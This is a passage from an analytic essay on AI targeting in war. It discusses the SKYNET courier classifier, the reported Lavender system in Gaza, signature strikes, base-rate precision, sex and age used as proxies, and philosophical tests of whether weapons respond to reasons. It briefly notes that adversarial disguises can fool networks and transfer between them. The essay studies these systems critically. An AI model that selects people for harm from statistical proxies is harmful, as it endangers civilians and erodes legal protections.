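Weapons running the same software are also more likely than soldiers to make the same mistake at once. Suppose a disguise has a 10% chance of fooling each of 100 sentries, independently. About 10 will be fooled, and the chance that all 100 will be is negligible. If 100 weapons run identical software that the disguise has a 10% chance of fooling, the average is still 10, but there is a 10% chance that every weapon fails in the same way. Using different software would help less than one might hope, because Ilyas and colleagues found that patterns made to fool one network often fooled networks of other designs, especially those that learned well from the first network's non-robust features. Soldiers' mistakes can be linked too, as when an army trains all its crews to trust the same display, but soldiers can still notice different things.

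Correcting a mistake can be quick for people. A sergeant can tell a platoon to check the boxes. Moore's complaint about the tyres was that a model might need six months of retraining, after which the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. If the enemy changes disguise every d days and an update takes u days, the model is up to date for this share of the time:

1 − u/d, or zero if u is longer than d

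If an enemy adopts a new disguise every 30 days, a model that takes 180 days to update is never up to date, while one that takes three days is up to date 90% of the time. Once an update is ready, armies can also send it to every weapon at once, while soldiers have to hear a warning and remember it. Machines could therefore be easier to correct than people, if armies can update them quickly.

Moore wants users in the field to label new images themselves and have the model retrained on them. But each update can introduce new errors. A model retrained to recognise bombers under tyres might also match other large objects with tyres on them. Article 36 accepts changes to a target profile between uses only if someone has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. Testing and approval add to u, and an army under attack will be tempted to shorten them.

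## Selecting people by behaviour and association

A closer look will usually identify a bomber, even one covered with tyres, but it may not show whether someone can be attacked, because no physical trait makes a person a lawful target. In a 2019 note on targeting people, the organisation Article 36 explains that members of non-state armed groups may lawfully be attacked if they have a continuous combat function, meaning that fighting is their lasting role in the group. A man who only keeps the group's accounts has no such function, though he may live on the same street as the fighters and phone the same people.

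A fighter can also suddenly stop being a legitimate target, through surrender or injury. Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify the person holding it as a target, even with data on their clothing, gestures, height and location.

Since one sensor reading reveals little, armies looking for unknown members of armed groups use weeks or months of records about behaviour, such as whom people call, where they travel and how often they change phones. Most documented systems that do this are decision-support systems, which leave humans to decide whether to attack. Three American and Israeli cases are nevertheless the best evidence on how well behaviour and association indicate target status, because an autonomous weapon using the same records would have to make the same inference.

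### Signature strikes

A signature strike is a drone attack on unidentified people who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity. The United States carried out many of them in Pakistan and Yemen. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that drones killed 500 "militants" between 2008 and 2010, of whom only 8% were prominent figures. According to Article 36, humans intervened before and during every use of force, so the strikes were not attacks by autonomous weapons.

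In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, summarised his examination of some of the 14 or more signatures that the United States had reportedly used. Under Heller's test, a strike is lawful only if the signature would make a person who really showed it a lawful target, and the attacker had enough evidence that the person showed it.

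| Signature | Heller's view |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate, but merely being armed is not |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate, but a mainly civilian compound is a target only during military use |
| Facilitating terrorism | Adequate for guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during hostilities, but not for recruiting, financing or feeding fighters |
| Being a military-aged male in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful |
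| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful |
| Travelling by truck in a group of armed men in an area under al-Qaeda's control | Never lawful |

The UCLA report attributes the last three verdicts to a lack of evidence. But the signature of age, sex and place already fails Heller's first test. Even a drone operator who was certain that a man was 25 and standing in such an area would have no legal ground for killing him. The US Defense Department's law of war manual also states that being a military-aged male is not enough to make someone a target.

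The signatures that pass describe conduct that a drone's camera may not be able to confirm. Heller points out that nearly all men in Yemen are armed, so a rifle in a truck means little there. He thinks an attacker has to follow someone over time and use intercepted communications and human sources to establish that the person belongs to an armed group. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants in places where agencies have few intercepts or informants, and agencies are unlikely to spend such resources on militants at those levels.

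Heller's test also assumes that the law of armed conflict applies. The United States holds that this law governs all signature strikes, but Heller disputes this. Where human rights law applies instead, killing someone for membership alone is much harder to justify.

Outsiders cannot measure how often the signatures were right, because the American government kept the signatures and the evidence secret. The government's own figures may not have shown this either. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless "explicit intelligence" proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this counting method as simple logic about who would be in such a place.

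Opinio Juris treats the rule as a definition of who could be attacked, but the Times described a way of counting the dead. Counting this way would still hide targeting mistakes. Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 60 fighters and 40 civilians on whom there is no intelligence. The official record would show 100 combatants, and anyone who used it to assess the signatures would conclude that their precision was 100%.

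### SKYNET

The clearest figures on selecting people by behaviour come from slides that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes an experiment in finding al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone records. Analysts had identifiers for a handful of couriers' phones and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly". They scanned about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

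A second NSA presentation lists behaviours that the programme considered, including receiving calls but making none, swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, visiting certain places regularly, travelling on particular days, and sharing contacts or journeys with others. A courier who fears surveillance might do all these things, but so might someone who has an old phone battery, makes weekly deliveries and can't afford many calls.

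NSA analysts trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on only seven known courier phones. They held back each phone in turn and tested whether the classifier could find it among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. When allowed to miss half the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. After the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, the rate fell to 0.008%, according to the NSA slide comparing the methods.

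Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that even a rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms out of 55 million. The lower rate would produce 4,400. The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan, which the precision formula requires. The table shows the precision for three possible numbers of couriers, assuming the classifier finds half of them.

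| Couriers among 55 million phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

At the better rate, there would have to be about 8,800 couriers for even half the matches to be correct. That rate is also uncertain, because 0.008% of 100,000 phones is only eight false alarms. Another sample of the same size could easily have given four or fifteen by chance, which would have changed the estimate for the whole country to about 2,000 or 8,000.

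The analysts also ranked all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top 500 the agency was already monitoring. The improved classifier found 21, whereas a random choice would have found fewer than one, so the classifier had evidently learned a real pattern. But not all monitored phones belong to couriers. For example, The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist as “Member of Al Qaeda”* (2015) reports that one of the same slides names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

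Zaidan had interviewed several al-Qaeda leaders, including Osama bin Laden. Such reporting requires unusual journeys and contact with some of the same people a courier would meet. Zaidan's profession was the innocent explanation for this pattern. Whoever prepared the presentation noted on the slide that he worked for Al Jazeera, but kept the label even though this fact should have raised doubts about it.

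Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the statistician Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the algorithm. His criticism seems fair, given the seven training examples. The title's claim goes well beyond the slides, which describe an experiment in finding phones and do not show that anyone launched a strike because of a score. Popular Science notes that nobody outside the agency knows whether it refined the system or abandoned it.

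How bad these numbers are depends heavily on what the classifier is used for. If there were 1,000 couriers, the better classifier would select about 4,900 of the 55 million phones, including those of 500 couriers. That would help an agency decide whose records to examine next, although it would also expose thousands of innocent people to surveillance. If the agency used the same list to choose whom to kill, nine out of ten people on it would not be couriers. Even a correct match would show only that someone carried messages. The agency would still have to determine whether the courier guided fighters or merely supported them, a distinction Heller draws.

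### Lavender

The most disputed case is Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

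According to the same investigation, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, Lavender rated each person from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in the general population.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

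| | Officers' account | IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that marks suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| Standing of its output | Officers treated it "as if it were a human decision" | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
| Human check | Often about 20 seconds, to make sure the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |

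The accounts in the last row may contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. On prediction, though, the two accounts cannot both be right, and some evidence does not depend on anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is Lavender or shares its technology.

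That does not establish how much the army relied on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

### What Lavender's scores would mean

The tool in the presentation uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give an algorithm data on some people they believe to be militants and on a much larger group whose status they do not know. The NSA's experiment was similar, with seven couriers and 100,000 people about whom the analysts knew nothing.

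Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 what such training can recover. Let c be the share of all militants who are in the labelled group. If developers labelled a random sample of militants, then

P(labelled | x) = c × P(militant | x)

The probability that someone with record x has a label is then proportional to the probability that they are a militant. Someone who knows c can divide the first probability by it to get the second. But intelligence officers are more likely to find militants who use phones carelessly or have contacts already under surveillance, so the algorithm may learn what makes people easy for officers to find. It would give high scores to civilians who use phones carelessly and have contacts under surveillance, and miss militants who avoid phones.

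No outsider has a list of Lavender's features. Human Rights Watch drew on a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". Sariel's examples of possible grounds for suspecting someone include social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeated changes of phone or address.

Contact with militants is reasonable evidence of membership, but their relatives, neighbours, doctors and landlords have contact with them too. Changes of address would have become much weaker evidence once the war began. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. A feature that had picked out people in hiding would now pick out people who obeyed the order. If the army kept the same threshold, more civilians could reach it even though Lavender worked the same way.

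Officers told Abraham that they knew Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that the figure came from a random sample of the program's predictions, which the intelligence unit checked and found to be 90% accurate, and that the army then approved the program's extensive use.

If 90% was the precision among the 37,000 people marked, then 3,700 of them were not militants by the unit's own standard. That standard may have been broader than the law's. GZERO Media quotes a source who worked with Lavender's developers as saying that some of the training data came from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, "who aren't considered militants". If the people checking the sample also treated such employees as militants, they would have counted them as correct predictions. Suppose such employees made up 15% of those they confirmed. Precision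 by legal status would then be 76.5%, and about 8,700 of the 37,000 would be unlawful targets.

The figure would also apply only to the threshold used in the test. Officers set the threshold above which someone could become a target, and lowering it would normally add people with weaker evidence against them. According to Ynetnews, one officer told reporters that superiors were always pressing for more targets.

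A quick check that the target is male would remove few of these mistakes. It would catch the error when a militant's wife is using his phone, but the civilians who resemble militants in the data are probably mostly men. If one in ten of the 3,700 errors involved a woman, the check would remove 370 people from the list and raise precision from 90% to 90.9%.

At 20 seconds each, officers could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At two hours each, the checks would take 74,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 37 analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the tools need not be immoral, and that the list might have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had investigated every person on it. That is plausible, so whether Lavender's use was defensible depends largely on how long the human check took and what it covered.

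The officers said that the army usually attacked the people on the list at home, often with their families present. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a marked person arrived there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its technical details. Tracking a phone adds another proxy, because operators assume that its owner is carrying it. If 90% of the marked people are militants, and the right person has the phone in 80% of cases whether or not they are a militant, the person carrying the phone is a marked militant only 72% of the time.

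The law generally judges a mistaken attack by whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. Taylor Woodcock, who defended a doctoral thesis on military AI in March 2026, told the University of Amsterdam that this could make AI errors easier to excuse, because a commander cannot foresee when an opaque system will fail. But a commander who knows that a tenth of the names are wrong can foresee roughly how many mistakes to expect, though not which ones. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall if states accept such probabilities in place of legal assessment. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls for a halt to AI target recommendations until states agree on rules for them.

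### Sex and age as proxies

Each of the three cases involves sex or age, or could easily involve them through other data. Most fighters are men of a certain age, so these traits are statistically useful in a classifier trained on known fighters. In Woodcock's example, AI is more likely to identify a middle-aged man as a target than a woman walking on the same road.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 2,500 are men of military age, and all 500 of the town's fighters are among them. Someone who marks every man of military age finds all the fighters, but 2,000 of the 2,500 people marked are civilians, so the precision is 20%.

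No serious system would select people by sex and age alone, but these traits affect how much other evidence it takes to reach a threshold. Across the whole town, the odds that a person is a fighter are 500 to 9,500. For a man of military age, they are 500 to 2,000. To reach a probability of 90%, a classifier has to raise the odds to 9 to 1, which means multiplying the town's odds by 171 but the man's by only 36. Measured in log-odds, his sex and age take him about 30% of the way from the town's odds to the threshold. He then needs only a few weak signs, such as a changed phone and a chance contact with a suspect, to cover the rest.

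Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, objects that profiling means judging people by their supposed membership of a category and applying to them a prediction based on how other people behaved. Brehm adds that the law of armed conflict prohibits adverse distinction by race, sex, religion and similar criteria. Human rights law is stricter. Authorities may not use force against someone solely or mainly on the basis of such criteria, and they need further facts that give reasonable grounds to suspect that particular person.

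What this prohibits is less clear when sex is one of 80 variables, as it could be in a system like SKYNET. Removing sex from the data may achieve little, because a classifier can infer it from travel, work and contacts. A developer could instead compare the shares of civilian men and civilian women that the classifier wrongly marks. In the town, marking every man of military age gives a false positive rate of 100% for civilian men of that age and zero for other civilians, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 21%. Article 36 adds that traits people can't easily change are especially hard to justify as grounds for attack. A civilian can't change his age, for example, the way a soldier can take off his insignia.

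Woodcock (2026) argues in *Human-machine (learning) interactions* that using machine learning can also reshape the legal categories. If analysts see a system mark thousands of men and few women, they may come to understand "target" as the kind of person the system usually marks. Woodcock told the University of Amsterdam that existing practice contains such mistakes and that AI reproduces them systematically, in a form that is hard to contest. The American counting rule, which involved no machine learning, supports her point about existing practice. Her point about AI is harder to establish from outside because it concerns how analysts reason over years of use.

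### Killing on a probability

Better data could reduce all these errors, but some philosophers think a moral problem would remain. Suppose an armed group occupies a compound where 100 men live. An intelligence officer knows that 95 are fighters and five are civilians whom the group forces to work there. One man walks out, and the drone operator cannot tell whether he is a fighter or a civilian. The probability that he is a fighter is 95%.

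Now suppose a scout reports seeing this man fire a mortar, and such reports are correct 95% of the time. The probability is the same, yet many people would find this a better basis for killing him. The question is whether they are right, and what could explain the difference.

Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a similar puzzle about courts in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). A taxi forces a woman off the road at night, and the only evidence against the Red Cab company is that it owns 60% of the taxis in town. Thomson thought the company should not have to pay on that basis, because a court needs individualised evidence, which is causally connected in the right way to the fact at issue. A witness who saw a red taxi would provide it, since the taxi's colour would help explain what she saw. The size of Red Cab's fleet has no such connection to this accident.

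On Thomson's account, the scout's report is individualised evidence because the man's firing of the mortar explains it. The composition of the compound is not, because the other 94 fighters would be there whatever this man did. The same distinction applies to features used by the real systems. A man's age is not individualised evidence, because it is not an effect of fighting. A courier may switch off his phone because he is a courier, so a switched-off phone could be individualised evidence, though weak. When a classifier combines both kinds of evidence in one score, an officer who sees a rating of 90 does not know whether it rests on what the person did or on who he resembles.

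David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if the accuser would probably not have had it if the accusation had been false. If the man had been a forced labourer, the scout would probably not have reported seeing him fire a mortar, but the figure of 95 out of 100 would have been almost the same.

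They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because they would not accept more wrong verdicts just to have verdicts based on knowledge. Their practical reason for valuing it is that convicting people because of the group they are in weakens each member's incentive to obey the law, since he faces the same risk of conviction whether or not he breaks it.

The argument applies quite well to war. If an army kills young men in a district because most young men there fight, a young man who stays at home is no safer for it. He may decide that he would be safer with a rifle and companions. Selecting people by their conduct gives them an incentive to stay out of the fighting, but only if they know what conduct puts them at risk. Civilians have no way to avoid matching a secret profile based on switching off phones, even if switching off a phone is individual conduct.

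In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Adil Haque asks how certain a soldier must be that someone is a combatant before firing. A court can acquit someone and accept that a guilty person may go free, but a soldier who holds fire may leave an enemy free to kill others. Haque's answer relies on the claim that killing a civilian is morally worse than allowing someone to die.

A simplified calculation shows what the asymmetry implies. Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter. Suppose that killing a fighter saves m lives on average, that killing a civilian saves none, and that killing a civilian counts k times as heavily as failing to save a life. The expected benefit then exceeds the expected wrong only if p × m > (1 − p) × k, which gives

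p > k / (k + m)

With k at 10, the attacker must be 91% sure if one life is at stake but only 33% sure if 20 are, so in the second case he could kill someone who is probably a civilian. Haque rejects this result. He holds that a soldier must reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing him, however much good the attack might do. But this requirement doesn't by itself settle whether facts about a group can support the belief. The probability for the officer watching the compound is 95%, well above the level most people need to believe something.

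Those who would permit the strike can reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer defends a similar view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A court trusts an eyewitness because of a generalisation about how often eyewitnesses are right, and the scout's 95% is the same kind of generalisation. If two methods are equally reliable, preferring one because it feels more personal seems hard to justify to the people the other would have saved.

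The reply is even stronger when the statistical method is more reliable. Suppose a profile is right 95% of the time and soldiers judging by eye are right 85% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, those based on the profile would kill 50 civilians, and those based on the soldiers' judgement would kill 150. An army that insisted on eyewitnesses because of a philosophical distinction would kill 100 more civilians.

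This comparison assumes that the army makes the same number of attacks either way, which reports from Gaza give reason to doubt. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that digital tools let them produce in days a number of targets that used to take far longer. At 95% precision, 10,000 attacks would kill 500 civilians, more than three times as many as the less accurate soldiers kill in their 1,000 attacks. The additional attacks might also save lives, but someone would have to show that they do.

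Brehm also objects that anyone who sets a threshold for such matching accepts in advance that a percentage of targets will be wrong. She draws on work that calls the killing of non-combatants a statistically necessary function of the matching, and she distinguishes this from allowing for the inaccuracy of artillery. The distinction is not entirely convincing, because an army that relies on eyewitnesses for 1,000 attacks can also predict that many of those attacks will have the wrong target. In both cases, the army can choose whether to look further before each attack.

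The difference between the compound and the scout matters most in practice for that choice. The group figure will stay at 95% for every man who walks out, including the five labourers, but an operator who waits can get better evidence about a particular man, and might see him unload crates under guard or join a mortar crew. If there is time to look, an operator who kills on the group figure gives up the only means of sparing the labourers. If there is no time and the man may be about to attack, Schauer's reply is much harder to reject, though such cases are rare among people whom an army finds asleep at home.

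Even the scout's evidence has a limit that matters in war. He reported what the man did with a mortar yesterday, but that doesn't establish whether the man has surrendered since.

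## Does following a proxy count as responding to reasons?

If the man who fired the mortar has since surrendered, his surrender is a decisive reason not to kill him. A weapon that detects his raised hands and holds fire has done what that reason required, but people could still disagree about whether it responded to his surrender or only to the position of his arms.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons and facts, but "respond" can mean at least three things, and a weapon can respond in one sense and not in another. On a weak reading, the system's behaviour only has to vary with the reasons. A stricter reading requires that the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. The most demanding reading requires the system to act for the right reason.

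### Where the condition comes from

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant reasons, however many layers of software and machinery lie between a human and the effects. They adapted this idea from a theory of moral responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza, who propose that people control an action when it comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism (*Moral Responsibility for Actions*, 2012, a chapter first published in 1998). A mechanism here is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

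In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the test in two parts. The mechanism has to lead the person to recognise relevant reasons in many circumstances (receptivity) and to act on some of them in some circumstances (reactivity). Someone with agoraphobia may be receptive to a reason without being reactive to it, because he recognises that he ought to go outside and help a person in danger but his phobia keeps him indoors.

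Weapons tend to have the opposite weakness. A weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects raised hands will do so every time it detects them, but it is hard to make it detect everything that matters. A mine's spring isn't receptive to surrender at all. A weapon could also be receptive without being reactive, if its camera software labelled raised hands but nobody had connected the label to the firing rule.

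Fischer and Ravizza set a low bar for reactivity because they want to know whether someone is responsible for an action. A soldier who usually recognises surrender, and would sometimes hold fire because of it, has enough control for others to blame him if he shoots a prisoner. Alfred Mele thought the bar too low even for people. He imagined an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it caught fire, but not to attend his daughter's wedding next door. This man seems to meet the bar. The bar is too low for weapons, because no commander should use a weapon that spares only some of the people it recognises as surrendering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no fixed bar and say people may need to choose a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

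### Varying with the reasons

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) explains tracking as covariation. A system tracks people's reasons if its performance varies with them, as the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature.

One simple measure of covariation is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it examines and nothing else scores 100 points, and one that is equally likely to attack lawful targets and everyone else scores zero. The mine scores zero, because soldiers and villagers set it off equally. If only enemy soldiers use a path, every explosion there may hit a lawful target, but the explosions can't vary with target status because everyone on the path has the same status.

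The tank classifier that relies on the background does much better on the ground where developers took the training pictures. There it marks about 98% of tanks and 2% of tractors, a difference of 96 points. After the fighting moves, it marks half of each, so the difference is zero, although the classifier has not changed. If tracking reasons is only covariation, then whether a classifier tracks them depends on where it is used, and a proxy is good enough for as long as the correlation lasts.

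Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers specify a "moral operational design domain", adapting a term from self-driving cars. It covers the situations in which a system can work and those in which it ought to. A commander who stayed within such a domain could use the background classifier on the firing range and make few mistakes. But a developer who hadn't noticed that the classifier relied on the background wouldn't know where to draw the domain's boundary.

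Covariation also can't always show what a system is tracking. The mercury in a thermometer should stay put when humidity changes but temperature doesn't. If the two always rose together, nobody could tell from the readings which one the mercury followed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe a person who always accepts a new job only because the salary is higher, and who therefore tracks money and not necessarily how rewarding the work is. If the well-paid jobs were also the rewarding ones, the person's choices would look the same whether they tracked money or rewarding work. To tell which, one would have to ask what the person would do if offered rewarding work at lower pay.

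### If the facts had been different

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, where questions of this kind are central. Applied to an attack, the theory's main condition is that the system would have held fire if the target had not been lawful. The second condition is that the system would still attack a lawful target if circumstances were somewhat different. A weapon that fails the second condition leaves some lawful targets unattacked, which is usually less serious than attacking an unlawful one.

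Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the main condition with a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It classified new pictures correctly while that pattern held, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The background classifier seems to fail in the same way, though it has a possible defence. Tractors are usually on farmland, so if the vehicle had been a tractor, it would probably have been there instead of on the firing range, and the classifier would have been right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule out this defence by requiring correct answers "in a great variety of possible worlds", including ones with snow and ones with green vegetation. A tester therefore has to change the vehicle and keep the background the same, and the classifier would then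 mark a tractor on the firing range as a tank.

For a munition like the Harpy, which compares radar emissions with a library, the answer depends on why the target would have been unlawful. The munition would have ignored the radar if it had belonged to an airport, because the signal would have been different. But it would have attacked if friendly troops had captured the radar and switched it back on, because the signal would have been the same. Similarly, a soldier who identifies enemies by their uniforms would not have fired if the man in front of him had been a farmer, who would have worn other clothes. If the man had surrendered, he would still have worn the uniform, and the result would depend on whether the soldier also noticed his raised hands.

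A system can therefore be sensitive to one way a target might be protected but not to another. Testers have to list the realistic ways and try each one.

The test also has to keep the method fixed. Nozick imagined a grandmother who sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But her belief would have come from the family, so this doesn't count against her eyesight. Similarly, a commander might say that he would not have launched the munition if there had been no enemy radars in the valley. That may be true, but it tests his decision to launch. Testing the munition means supposing that it is already in the air and asking what it would do if the radar it found were not hostile.

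### Acting for the right reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second is that even a machine that made no moral mistakes could not act for the right reasons.

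Purves and colleagues imagine a racist man who hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He enlists when his country fights a just war against an army made up mostly of that group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets, but he does it out of hatred. Purves and colleagues expect people to object to deploying him anyway. They also think people would be uneasy about a sociopath who kills only lawful targets but gives no weight to moral reasons. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, in their view.

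Purves and colleagues base their claim about machines on theories of what it means to take something as a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, it roughly means having a belief-like attitude that a fact counts in favour of an action. For Mark Schroeder, the fact has to strike you as salient, so that you find yourself thinking about it when you think about the action. Purves and colleagues hold that artificial intelligence cannot have either attitude, so in their view a weapon that spared every surrendering soldier would still not spare them *because* they had surrendered.

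Some philosophers of mind would dispute this. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt 2021) treats beliefs partly as functional states, which represent how things are and lead a person or machine to act as if something were true. If a belief is only that, a weapon could have one. Purves and colleagues therefore need a more demanding account of the mind, and the strength of their argument depends on the strength of that account.

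*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues instead that real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reason, whereas a weapon cannot act for the wrong one. It concludes that the weapon is morally preferable unless it is compared with an idealised soldier. Suppose 90 soldiers out of 100 would kill for good reasons and 10 out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines removes 10 bad motives but also 90 good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a good motive is worth when the outcome is the same, and the unease about the sociopath suggests that it is worth something.

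It is hard to say how much it matters that a machine does not act for moral reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. In the 2015 paper, Purves and colleagues call the lack of moral reasons a *pro tanto* objection, one that always counts against using autonomous weapons but that other considerations can outweigh. If these weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, using them could still be right.

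One could also object that a rifle doesn't act for reasons either, and that only the person firing it needs to. Purves and colleagues would answer that a rifle doesn't choose whom to kill. This answer is stronger for a weapon that selects among several types of target than for one that searches for emitting radars, where the commander has a reason to destroy any hostile radar in the valley. But his reason concerns radars of that kind, and no one has considered the particular radar that the munition finds.

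### The four cases compared

The table applies each test to the mine, the munition, the background classifier and the soldier.

| System | Behaviour varies with target status | Would have held fire if the target had been unlawful | Acts for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine triggered by weight | No | No | No, but it makes no choice |
| Munition that matches radar emissions | Yes, where only the enemy uses such radars | Yes for an airport radar, no for a captured one | No |
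| Vehicle classifier that relies on background | Yes on the original ground, no after the move | No | No |
| Soldier who fires at a uniform | Yes, while people keep to the convention | Yes for a farmer, but for a man who surrenders only if the soldier looks for other signs | Possibly |

The verdicts differ most for the classifier. On familiar ground, it could test as well as the munition, and the difference between them appears only when the vehicle or ground changes. The test in the last column gives the same answer for every machine, so it can't help a commander choose between weapons.

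An ordinary mine tracks target status worst of all, yet the right-reasons objection hardly applies to it. Purves and colleagues accept that a mine that could recognise soldiers would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the more advanced one chooses whom to kill. They add that the advanced mine might still be a moral improvement, since ordinary mines kill civilians and soldiers alike.

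The racist soldier is the reverse case, since he could pass the first two tests and fail the last. Someone trying to surrender is better off facing an opponent who would notice the attempt than one with good motives who would not.

The counterfactual interpretation fits the tracking condition best of the three. Covariation is too easy to satisfy, since a proxy can meet it just because of where someone happens to use it. Acting for the right reason is more than the text requires, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to respond to *human* reasons and do not say that the machine must have reasons of its own. The right-reasons argument may still be a good objection to some weapons, even ones that satisfy the tracking condition.

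### Human perception also works through signs

A rifleman, like a camera, can't directly see that a man is a combatant. He infers it from the colour of the man's clothes, the outline of a rifle and the way the man moves. A doctor likewise infers an infection from a fever and treats it. If relying on signs prevented a system from responding to reasons, it would also prevent people from responding to any reason they couldn't observe directly.

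People can also rely on poor signs. Devitt describes a combatant who concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him, although the charity helps fighters too. The combatant is right, but only by luck. Some attackers see no signs of the target at all. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) describes a case from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a pilot bombs a military compound without ever seeing it, at night, in heavy rain and under cloud. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, and GPS guides it.

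This objection refutes the claim that following a proxy can never count as responding to a reason. But some ways of following a proxy may still be better than others, and defenders of human judgement can point to several differences between how people and machines use proxies.

A person who infers from a uniform that someone may be attacked can drop that inference when the wearer surrenders. A soldier who fired at every uniform, whatever else he saw, would be no more responsive to reasons than a camera that detects uniforms. But designers can program exceptions into a weapon too. Suppose 50 soldiers surrender to a weapon that recognises raised hands and white cloth. Forty use these signs, and the other ten lie face down or throw their rifles into a river. If the weapon detects 90% of the signs on its list, it spares 36 soldiers and attacks 14. Even if it detected every sign on its list, it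 would still attack the ten who surrendered in other ways.

Some defeaters also depend on facts that are hard to list as patterns. Additional Protocol I protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but not paratroopers. Whether a man under a parachute is protected therefore depends on why he jumped, which his appearance may not show. A soldier who saw the burning aircraft would understand that the man should not be attacked, even if training had never covered parachutes.

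A large model trained on images and text might recognise an unusual surrender that no designer had listed. However, in the counting tests described earlier, models often gave the usual number when the picture had been altered to show a different one. Such models are therefore likely to miss defeaters, which are unusual facts in a familiar scene. People also miss defeaters, especially when frightened, and experiments are needed to find out whether people or models miss more of them.

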